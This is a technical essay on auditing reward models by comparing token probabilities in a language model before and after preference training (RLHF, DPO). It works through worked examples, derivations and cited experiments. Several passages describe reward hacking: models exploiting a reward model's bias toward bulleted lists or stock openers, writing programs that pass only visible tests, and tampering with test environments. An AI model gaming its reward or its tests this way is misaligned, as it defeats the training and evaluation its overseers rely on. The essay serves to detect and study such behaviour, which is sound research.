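# Finding what a reward model rewards from the tokens that preference training makes more likely

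## Preference training, reward models and the question asked of the tokens

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot in which developers train a language model on judgements of which response to a prompt is better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, and it affects the style of answers as much as their content, including their length, whether they use prose or lists, and how they begin and end. Because people cannot judge every response the model writes during training, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements and score each response. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. The language model learns whatever the reward model scores highly, which may differ from what the human judges wanted.

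It is hard to find out what a particular reward model scores highly, because it is a large neural network that outputs only a number, and companies that release a language model often don't release the reward model. One possible shortcut is to look at the language model instead. Preference training changes how likely it is to produce each token, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a control symbol such as the stop token that ends a response. Comparing those likelihoods before and after training might show what the reward model rewarded.

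### From hidden state to probability

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far (the context), and the software picks one and appends it. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

Most current models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing* as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer passes the context through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces a list of numbers called the final hidden state. The unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights per token, then turns that list into a score for each token, called a logit. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies the token's row by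 the hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this last step the language modelling head. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

Take a toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, (2, 1):

| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability |
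|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| hyphen that opens a list item | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| stop token | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Now suppose training raises the hyphen's logit from 1 to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probabilities become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The logit difference, after minus before, is 1 for the hyphen and 0 for the others. The log ratio, which is the log of the new probability minus the log of the old one, is about 0.65 for the hyphen and −0.35 for each of the others. "The" and the stop token lost probability even though their logits didn't change, because probabilities must sum to one. Within a single context, the two measures differ by the same constant for every token (here 0.35), so they rank the tokens in the same order.

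### Training on pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. They then have that model write two responses to each of many prompts, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, they train the language model against the reward model with reinforcement learning.

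The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small added layer that produces a single number, often from the hidden state at the response's last token. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ for the response the judge chose and $y_r$ for the one the judge rejected. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is

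$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores two points lower. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score. Each score covers a whole response, and each pair records which response the judge chose but not which words led to that choice. If chosen responses contain lists more often than rejected ones do, the reward model can easily lower the loss by scoring lists highly, whether or not anyone chose a response because of its lists.

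The amount of data need not be large. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT inherited, Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. In that last phase the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. Without a brake the model could drift into text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the checkpoint at which preference training began. The quantity they maximize is

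$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. A small β leaves it freer to chase the score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and an unrestrained model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

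In practice, the training code estimates the penalty by taking a response the model has just written and adding up the log ratios of its tokens. Anyone with the two saved checkpoints can compute the same log ratios later. Since the objective penalizes every departure from the reference model, a departure that survives training suggests that the reward model rewarded it. Under ideal conditions, an equation relates the departure to the reward.

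This procedure is heavy. In the common version, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out, developers must hold four models in memory at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs only the first two. Its loss for one pair is

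$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that β times the log ratio of the whole response replaces the reward model's score. This quantity is called the implicit reward. DPO therefore fits the reward and trains the language model in a single step on the preference pairs, without sampling new responses.

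Developers have trained many open models with DPO, including Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 from the research institute Ai2. The DPO step uses no separate reward model, even if the developers have trained one for another purpose. For that step, the question of what the reward model rewards becomes the question of what this particular model learned to favor from the preference pairs.

### A reward model that likes lists

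Suppose the people who judged the pairs wanted clear answers, and the clear answers in the data happened to use bulleted lists more often than the unclear ones. The reward model fitted to these pairs gives any response about one extra point for having bullets. At first, the language model answers a question about the boiling point of water at sea level with "100 °C" and scores 2.0. A response that spreads the same fact over three bullets scores 3.0. After a few thousand updates, the model answers nearly everything in bullets. The average score has risen by a point, but readers find the answers no clearer.

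This is reward model exploitation, a gain in reward score from a feature the reward model overvalues, without the improvement that the score should measure. If readers had found the bullets a point clearer, the same change in the language model would count as a success, and the same tokens would have become more likely. A comparison of checkpoints can therefore show at best that training favoured lists, not whether it favoured them too much, which depends on how much clearer readers find them.

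The more familiar term, reward hacking, is broader. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, also applies it to cases such as writing programs that pass only the visible tests and tampering with the test environment. These cases don't involve a learned score from a reward model.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, describes exploitation of surface features as the most common form of reward hacking, with verbosity and deferential formatting as typical examples. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) and *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trace it to the same cause as in the invented case, a reward model that has learned features that only correlate with human preference. Some of the symptoms are single tokens or stock phrases. Lambert mentions early chat models that opened with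 "Certainly!", and models that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training had given those tokens high scores.

He also prints a real pair of answers that resembles the invented one. Before DPO, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 answered a question about reinforcement learning from human feedback in four paragraphs of prose. After a variant of DPO that controls for length, it wrote two paragraphs, then numbered items with bold headings, then further lists of applications and challenges. One prompt is weak evidence, and we can't tell from this pair whether the judges liked lists or the training overshot. But the change in format is clear, and it involves a small set of tokens: digits, hyphens and the asterisks that mark bold type.

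A developer who learns of such a bias can try to repair the reward model, though the repair may not last. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment with Dynalize, which detects exploits during training and penalizes them. The researchers used the exploits it had found, along with responses that showed them, to train a new reward model, which was as accurate as the old one on test pairs. When they trained a language model against the new reward model, scores on an outside evaluation again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were different. So a list of biases goes out of date when the reward model changes, and ordinary test accuracy gives little warning of them. Anyone who wants to know what a reward model rewards has to repeat the analysis for each new model, so it matters how much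 work the analysis takes.

### The proposal

If training against the reward model that rewards lists makes hyphens and asterisks more likely, someone with the language model from before and after that training could look for the rise. They would run both checkpoints over the same text, subtract the earlier logits from the later ones at each position, and rank the tokens by how much or how often their logits rose. This ranking is a token readout. If list markers were at the top, a reader would suspect a bias towards lists without having used the reward model.

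Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find what training changed. Much of this work examines the models' internal activations, but *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the output logits, on general text such as random web pages. Its premise is that training changes a model's predictions even on unrelated text. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cake baking may give the token "cake" a higher probability in passages that have nothing to do with cake. If the same holds for preference training, researchers can look for a bias without first guessing which prompts bring it out.

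One of their results is good evidence that a readout can recover the subject matter of training, but it does not show that a readout can recover what a reward model rewards. They took a model in which other researchers had planted 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for instance that recipes score better with chocolate in them. The readout contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate". But these beliefs were about imaginary reward models, and the readout did not come from comparing a model before and after training against a reward model that actually rewarded chocolate. Several of the highest-ranked tokens were variants of "AI", which one would expect from a model that had learned a great deal about AI reward models, but not from a recipe-scoring bias.

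The method still has practical advantages. It needs only two checkpoints with the same tokenizer and a modest amount of text, not access to the reward model or the preference data. A readout also detects changes too small to notice in the model's responses. A token whose probability rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 will still hardly ever appear, yet its log ratio is 4.6, far larger than the hyphen's in the toy example. The method also requires no hypothesis, whereas someone who reads sampled responses has to know roughly what to look for. In the auditing exercises that Kocher and colleagues cite, some teams failed to uncover planted biases after tens of hours of researchers' time.

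Three questions need answers before anyone should rely on this method. The first is whether a rise in a token's probability implies that the reward model rewards that token. The reward model scores whole responses, so a token might become more likely because of what tends to follow it. The second is whether the method works in practice on the biases people worry about most. Lists have their own punctuation, but length has no token of its own and might show up only as a lower probability of the stop token in the middle of an answer. The third is whether something else works better. Someone with the reward model can score the same answer with and without its bullets, and someone with only the two checkpoints can have each answer a few hundred prompts and count the lists.

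## What a change in a token's probability implies about the reward

### The optimum

The objective of reinforcement learning, expected reward minus the KL penalty, has an exact solution. If training finds it, the trained model's probability for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. When β is 1, a response that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. When β is 0.1, the same point is worth a factor of 22,000.

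Huang, in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*, gives a short proof. For a fixed prompt, a few lines of algebra turn the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

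Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is impractical to compute because it involves every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the log ratios therefore determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels when we compare two responses to that prompt. If β is 0.1 and one response's log ratio is 2 higher than another's, the reward model scores the first response 0.2 higher.

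### From responses to tokens

A readout ranks tokens, but in the usual implementation the reward model gives only one score, at the end of the response (see the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the original DPO paper, derives what the optimum implies for each token.

They treat writing a response as a series of choices. Choosing the token $a$ in the context $s$ leads to a new context $s'$ with $a$ at the end. Each context has a value, $V^*(s)$, which is the best achievable total from there on, counting the reward still to come and subtracting the KL penalty still to pay. After the stop token there is nothing to come, so the value is zero. At the optimum,

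$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is any reward given at that token. The right-hand side is called the advantage in reinforcement learning, and it is the value of a choice minus the value of the situation where it is made.

When the score arrives only at the end, $r(s,a)$ is zero for every token but the last. The log ratio of a word in the middle of a response then reflects only how much the word raised the value of the response so far. For the stop token, β times the log ratio is the score of the response as it stands minus the value of carrying on.

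The value also has an explicit formula. Let the reference model finish the response from context $s$ in every way it might, weight each completion by its probability, and compute

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta) \,\big|\, s\big].$$

Adding up the advantages along a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the response's score minus the value of the prompt, which gives the equation for whole responses again.

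### A word that rises without being rewarded

Suppose β is 1 and the reference model opens its answer with "Sure" or "No", each with probability 0.5. After "Sure" it writes a list or prose with equal probability. After "No" it always writes prose. The reward model gives 1 to a list and 0 to prose.

The value after "Sure" is log(0.5*e* + 0.5), or 0.62. The value after "No" is 0, and the value of the prompt is log(0.25*e* + 0.75), or 0.36. These three numbers determine everything that training does:

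| Context | Choice | Probability before | Probability after | Log ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Sure" | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.62 − 0.36 |
| Prompt | "No" | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0 − 0.36 |
| After "Sure" | list | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 1 − 0.62 |
| After "Sure" | prose | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.62 | 0 − 0.62 |
| After "No" | prose | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 − 0 |

Training makes "Sure" more likely because lists come after it and the reward model rewards lists. It doesn't reward the word itself. An answer that begins with "Sure" and continues in prose scores 0, the same as one that begins with "No". For an answer with "Sure" and a list, the log ratios add up to 0.64, and the opening word accounts for about two fifths of that. Someone who looked only at the first position might conclude that the reward model rewards agreement.

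The rise also depends on how the reference model tends to continue each opening. If "No" also led to a list half the time, the two openings would have the same value and the probability of "Sure" would stay at 0.50, even though the reward model still rewarded lists. For the early chat models that opened with "Certainly!", the word's log ratio is compatible with either a reward model that rewarded the word itself or one that rewarded the answers in which it happened to occur.

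Calling the value in the identity "expected later reward" is slightly inaccurate, because the value gives extra weight to the best completions, which the trained model will go on to favour. A small β makes this weighting extreme. *TokenRatio* (2026), which describes a way of training on preferences token by token, uses a plain average in one version of its method. This is the expected reward if the reference model finishes the response after the token. By that measure, "Sure" is worth 0.5 and "No" is worth 0. Suppose instead that "Sure" leads to a list only one time in twenty, while "No" always leads to an answer that scores 0.5. Answers with "Sure" now score 0.05 on average. With β at 1, training lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.50 to 0.40. With β at 0.1, training raises it to 0.88. So a token can become more likely even though the responses that contained it scored badly on average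 before training.

Zero is not quite neutral either, because log ratios should average slightly below zero on text that the reference model wrote. At the first position, the two log ratios average −0.05 when weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues show that this average equals minus the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, so it is negative wherever training changed the probabilities. They use this to explain why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO, particularly if developers first fine-tuned the reference model on those responses.

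### Different token rewards, same log ratios

In the example, the natural description is that the list earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Another description is that "Sure" earns 1, a list after it earns 0, and prose after it earns −1. Both give every response the same total, so the trained model and all its log ratios are the same. Someone with the two checkpoints can't tell a reward for lists from a reward for "Sure" combined with a penalty for not following it with a list.

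Rafailov and colleagues define two token rewards as equivalent if one can turn the first into the second by assigning a number to each context and adding to each token's reward the number for the context after the token minus the number for the context before it. Earlier work had shown that this change does not affect the optimal behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not affect the predicted preferences either, and that every family of equivalent rewards contains one that is β times the log ratio. The log ratios are therefore a valid way of dividing a response's reward among its tokens, but only one of infinitely many. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, use log ratios to decide how much freedom DPO should give each token. They accept this limitation and treat the log ratio as a convention that is useful because it is reproducible for a given pair of models.

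The log ratio of a whole response is therefore more reliable than the log ratios of its parts, and experiments also suggest this. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe token credits as only "weakly identified", because many ways of dividing credit among tokens fit the same outcome, and warn that the credits may reflect formatting rather than quality. They trained models on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, then used log ratios to pick the best of several complete solutions and, in a test called ProcessBench, to find the step at which a solution goes wrong. For comparison, they trained another model to predict the final outcome from every partial solution.

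At 0.6 billion parameters, the comparison model scored 39.1 on ProcessBench, while log ratios from DPO scored 27.8 and log ratios from another method that uses only outcomes scored 25.4. The gap was much smaller on complete solutions, where the scores were 28.1, 26.3 and 25.1. At 8 billion parameters, the ProcessBench scores were 45.6, 42.4 and 42.2, and the scores on complete solutions were practically equal. Part of the gap on ProcessBench may come from format, because its solutions look different from those in the training data. But a readout on random web pages changes the format even more.

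### Token credit in a real model

Rafailov and colleagues tried the token reading on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The training data recorded only which summary people preferred. In one test post, someone who had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. They then computed β times the log ratio for each token in both versions.

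The tokens for the false salary and the false position stood out, while the others kept similar values in both versions. An advantage should behave this way. Once "250k" is in the context, the context's value already reflects that error, so the words after it aren't penalized for it, and the second error shows up separately. Two more altered summaries gave the same result, with "busted knee" in a post about running and "iPhone" in a post about cameras.

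The researchers selected these three examples and gave no count of how often the method fails. Factual errors are also a favourable case because they occur in specific words, while a preference for long answers does not correspond to any particular words in the text.

But the same paper contains an indirect sign of a length bias. If log probabilities encode the learned reward, searching for highly probable responses should find highly rewarded ones. The researchers used beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at each step instead of one. Keeping five made the summaries win 10–15% more often against the preferred human summaries, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five made the summaries far longer, and they won less often. The researchers interpret this as over-optimization of the learned reward.

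Log ratios can also expose a fault in the model itself. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train models that translate questions into database queries. One model's share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%, while the average implicit reward of its own output kept increasing. One broken query had an exceptionally high log ratio at a wrong token. That token never occurred in the training data, so no preference pair can have rewarded it directly.

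### Scores for unfinished responses

A reward model's score for an unfinished response, such as "Sure" alone after the prompt, can be meaningless, so it is not a reliable test of whether the model rewards that word. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss compares only finished responses, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss whatever scores it gives unfinished ones.

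Their extreme example is a reward model that gives the right score to every finished response and zero to every unfinished one. If it is used to steer a language model by adding the score of each candidate continuation to that token's logit, every token except the last keeps its reference probability. Preference training against the same reward model would change the probabilities from the first token on, as it did for "Sure", because the value of a context depends on how the response might end.

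A token's log ratio should therefore be compared with the change in value. Computing that change exactly requires summing over all possible completions, and their number grows exponentially with length, so in practice one has to estimate it by sampling completions and scoring them.

The experiments suggest that partial scores usually aren't arbitrary, although the theorem shows that they can be. Rashid and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large on the Reddit summaries with a reward model trained only on whole responses. The resulting summaries averaged 1.57 on a separate reward model, against −0.11 without steering, so the partial scores must have carried information. They then trained the reward model on partial summaries too, labelling each with the outcome of the summary it came from. This raised the average to 2.36, close to the 2.41 from full reinforcement learning. On a dialogue task the improvement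 was within the margin of error. A partial score gives a useful indication of what comes later, but it is a poor way to judge a single word.

### Where real training departs from the theory

The identity assumes that training reached the optimum, that the model can represent the optimum, and that β is known. Real training runs violate all three assumptions to some degree.

Developers stop training when the budget runs out or the output starts to get worse, not at the optimum. Zhao and colleagues tracked the log ratios through a DPO run and found only a 56% overlap between the tokens with the largest ratios early in training and those with the largest ratios late in training. The ranking settled gradually. A readout taken early in a run may therefore highlight different tokens from one taken a few hundred steps later.

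Reinforcement learning also learns only from responses the model writes during training. By the formula, a phrase that the reference model produces once in a billion responses should become exponentially more likely if it scores well, but a run with tens of thousands of prompts will almost certainly never produce it. A token's absence from the readout is therefore only weak evidence that the token doesn't affect the reward.

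The formula also lets every context have its own probabilities, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Training that makes hyphens more likely in answers about cooking will probably make them more likely elsewhere too. *Diff Mining* depends on this carry-over, even though the carry-over breaks the identity. A random web page has no prompt, response or score, so the identity doesn't apply there, and a token can become more likely only through carry-over.

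Not knowing β is the least serious of the three problems. β multiplies every log ratio equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking and is needed only to convert them into points of reward. But some runs have no meaningful β. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses random rewards to probe what language models can do, sets β to 0 for training on correct answers and to 0.01 for training on random rewards. Even when β is 0.01, the code treats the reference model's probabilities as constants, so changing them would not change the update. The paper therefore doesn't interpret β as a pull towards the reference model. When β is 0, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the size of a log ratio depends mostly on how long training lasted.

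The calculation produces an implicit reward even when its assumptions fail. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some token reward, so any two checkpoints will yield an implicit reward, including two that differ only by supervised fine-tuning. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) makes a similar argument for that case, treating the logits after supervised fine-tuning as estimates of future reward, up to a constant for each context. Comparing a preference-trained model with a checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning would therefore mix the effects of both stages, and the calculation could not separate them.

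### Adding the difference to another model

If a logit difference reflects what training rewarded, adding it to a different model should make that model favor the same behavior. Rafailov and colleagues showed that earlier methods of this kind amount to adding the advantage to the second model's logits. *Logit Grafting* (2026) subtracts the logits of a small base model from those of its post-trained version and adds the difference to a larger model's logits at each generation step. It proves that the combined distribution is the unique optimum of a reward objective with a KL penalty.

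Within the Qwen family, the difference from a model with 1.5 billion parameters closed 84–92% of the gap in mathematics scores between a 7-billion-parameter base model and its fully post-trained version. After the researchers mapped one vocabulary onto the other, the same difference also improved a model from another family, raising Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15%.

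Logit differences capture much of the effect of post-training in a form that doesn't depend on one model's weights. The result is less informative about rewards, because post-training here includes everything done between the base model and the finished one, and the optimality proof applies to any logit difference one adds, whether or not a reward model produced it.

The experiments also suggest looking at positions where the model was unsure how to continue, since grafting changed only 4–13% of the generated tokens, mostly at those positions. Zhao and colleagues found that log ratios also fluctuate most between checkpoints where the reference model is unsure, although the link was weaker for tokens with large log ratios. A high log ratio at one such position could therefore easily be noise, but a token that becomes more likely at hundreds of them probably reflects something the model learned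 in training.

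## Choosing what to compare: unembedding weights, final hidden states or output logits

Every token readout starts by subtracting one checkpoint's values from the other's. Someone with both checkpoints can subtract the unembedding matrices, which requires no text, or run both models on the same text and subtract either the final hidden states or the logits. Simple algebra relates these three differences and shows what each leaves out.

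### Splitting the logit difference

Write $W$ for the reference model's unembedding matrix and $h$ for its final hidden state in some context, so that its logits are $Wh$. Most current models normalize the hidden state just before this multiplication. They divide it by its root-mean-square size and multiply each entry by a learned weight. Here $h$ means the state after normalization. If training changes the matrix by $\Delta W$ and the state by $\Delta h$, the trained model's logits are $(W+\Delta W)(h+\Delta h)$, and the logit difference is

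$$\Delta z = \Delta W\,h \;+\; W\,\Delta h \;+\; \Delta W\,\Delta h.$$

The weight term, $\Delta W\,h$, is the change from applying the new matrix to the old hidden state. The hidden-state term, $W\,\Delta h$, is the change from applying the old matrix to the new hidden state, so it includes the effects of training on all the earlier layers. The product term, $\Delta W\,\Delta h$, is nonzero only if both have changed, and it is tiny when both changes are small.

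In the toy model, the hidden state was (2, 1) and the hyphen's row was (0, 1). Training could raise the hyphen's logit by one point in either of two ways:

| Change | "The" | Hyphen | Stop token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyphen's row becomes (0, 2) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Hidden state becomes (2, 2) | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Both | 0 | +3 | −2 |

When both happen, the hyphen gains three points, one from each change and one from the product term. The stop token loses two points whenever the hidden state changes, because its row, (1, −2), has a negative entry where the state grew. A change to a row affects one token, but a change to the hidden state affects every token whose row has a nonzero dot product with that change. A real model may have a few thousand numbers in its hidden state and more than 100,000 tokens, so training can't move the state in a way that affects only one token. Some tokens will appear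 in a readout only because their rows resemble the row of a token that mattered.

The unembedding matrix and the final hidden states also have no fixed meaning separately, because rotating every hidden state and rotating the matrix to match would leave the logits unchanged. Subtracting one checkpoint's hidden states from another's therefore makes sense only if both checkpoints use the same coordinates. They probably do when one checkpoint was made by training the other a little further. Comparing logits doesn't require shared coordinates.

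### When the weight term is zero or hard to read

Many developers train with low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze the original weights and train small added matrices, usually in the attention and feed-forward layers. If the output layer has no adapter, $\Delta W$ is zero and the whole logit difference is $W\,\Delta h$. Comparing unembedding weights will then show no difference, however much the model's behaviour has changed. You can check for this by subtracting one saved unembedding matrix from the other.

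The weight term is harder to interpret when the model uses one matrix both to read its input and to produce its logits, as some models do to save memory. Training then adjusts each token's row for both purposes. The row for "recipe" might move because the word was common in the training prompts, even if training did not push the model to write it more or less often. One can still compute $\Delta W\,h$ correctly, but the change in a row is weak evidence of how training changed the token's role in the output.

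### How far the output layer moves

Nobody seems to have published the sizes of the three terms for a language model trained against a reward model. The closest measurements come from DPO and from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the response, for example by comparing its answer to a maths problem with the correct answer.

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) tracks how much the unembedding matrix changes during DPO training for five behaviours. The change grew steadily with the number of training steps, and it grew faster for behaviours whose preferred and rejected examples were easier to tell apart. A large change may therefore mean that a preference was easy to learn rather than strong. The experiment does not compare this change with the change in the hidden state. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), a theoretical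 analysis of DPO, lets both the matrix and the hidden states change over time, so it doesn't justify ignoring either.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports how much the weights changed, layer by layer, in two models trained with reinforcement learning on maths. In a 14-billion-parameter model with all weights trainable, the output layer's relative change was about two fifths of that in the attention and feed-forward layers. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, the output layer did not change at all. No weight in the first model moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. Yet after training, that model's score on AIME, a maths competition, fell from 0.458 to 0.222 in tests where it reasoned at length before answering. These are single runs, but they show that tiny changes in the weights can accompany large changes in behaviour.

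Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, count changed weights instead. About 98% of the output-layer weights of Qwen3-14B differed from the original after either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that reinforcement learning works mainly by reshaping the output layer, but the evidence is thin. The count treats a negligible change like a large one. The total size of the change across the model was also within 1.5% in all three of their runs, although the learning rates differed by a factor of 50, which suggests that the measurement mostly reflects something the runs had in common.

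The size of $\Delta W$ is a poor guide to its effect. Under plain gradient descent, each update to a token's row is a multiple of the hidden state at that position. The accumulated change therefore points towards hidden states from training, and it can affect logits in similar contexts far more than one would expect from its average size. Computing $\Delta W\,h$ on relevant text is a better way to tell whether the output layer matters.

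### Where DPO made a model less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced how DPO changed GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B. They made 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations and trained each model to prefer the non-toxic one. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, GPT-2's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

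Training barely changed the weights. Every set kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction, and the average difference in norm was below 0.00001. GPT-2's unembedding matrix was the only exception, with a difference below 0.001. That figure is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the matrix changed a hundred times as much as the other weights. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for input and output, which makes the change harder to interpret.

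The researchers traced the lower toxicity to a change in the hidden state. GPT-2's feed-forward layers contain vectors that promote swear words and insults when the hidden state activates them. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, but small changes across many earlier layers added up to an offset that kept the hidden state away from the regions that activate them. When the researchers multiplied the weights that trigger just seven of the vectors by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458. Llama 2 had no such offset, but its feed-forward layers have gates, which scaled down the toxic vectors after DPO.

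Reading tokens directly from changes in the weights can be misleading. In GPT-2, most of the relevant weight vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset they produced. They belonged to neurons that were inactive on these prompts. GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative value, and multiplying by that value reverses the direction of the weight change. A list of tokens read from those weight changes could easily show tokens that training suppressed as ones it promoted.

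The experiment covered one behaviour in two older models, and the toxic continuations came from an algorithm guided by a toxicity classifier. Training a different preference, such as one for lists, might change other layers. But here preference training clearly worked mainly through $\Delta h$, which comparing unembedding matrices would miss.

### Logits have no fixed zero

Adding the same number to every logit in a context leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose training raises the hyphen's logit by one in the toy model, as before, but also adds three to every logit. The raw differences are now 3, 4 and 3. The stop token's logit has risen by three, although its probability has still fallen. The added constant doesn't affect the training loss, so it can differ before and after training, and from one context to the next.

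The constant doesn't affect the ranking of tokens within a context, the gap between two tokens, or log ratios. It also doesn't affect a ranking by average logit difference if every token is averaged over the same contexts, because the constants then add the same amount to each average.

The problem arises when the contexts differ. If someone averages each token's logit difference only over the places where that token occurs, a token that tends to occur where the constant is large will rank too high. The constant also distorts comparisons between positions, such as the start and the middle of an answer, as well as fixed thresholds and scores based on absolute or squared differences. Log ratios remove the constant, and so does subtracting the average logit difference over the whole vocabulary in each context.

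Another option is to measure the gap between two specific tokens. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses the fact that

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = h \cdot (w_a - w_b),$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows for tokens $a$ and $b$. In the toy model, the gap between the hyphen and "The" is (2, 1) · (−1, 1), or −1, which matches their logits of 1 and 2. If a preference pair consists of just these two tokens, the gradient of the gap with respect to the hidden state lies along the difference between their rows. This makes the gap a natural measure for a specific question, such as whether training favoured a list marker over an ordinary first word.

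The unembedding matrix has a similar ambiguity. Adding the same vector to every row adds the same number to every logit in a given context, so it doesn't change the model's output probabilities. Anyone who ranks tokens by how far their rows moved should subtract the average row change first.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies an output comparison to preference-trained models, averaging each token's log ratio after DPO. The constant is therefore not a problem, even though the tokens occur in different contexts. Most tokens became less likely. With a weaker KL constraint, large differences appeared for a small set of tokens, and the difference for the stop token also grew. An output comparison can therefore detect changes in the stop token's probability, though these could have causes other than a reward for length.

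### Reading a hidden-state change as tokens

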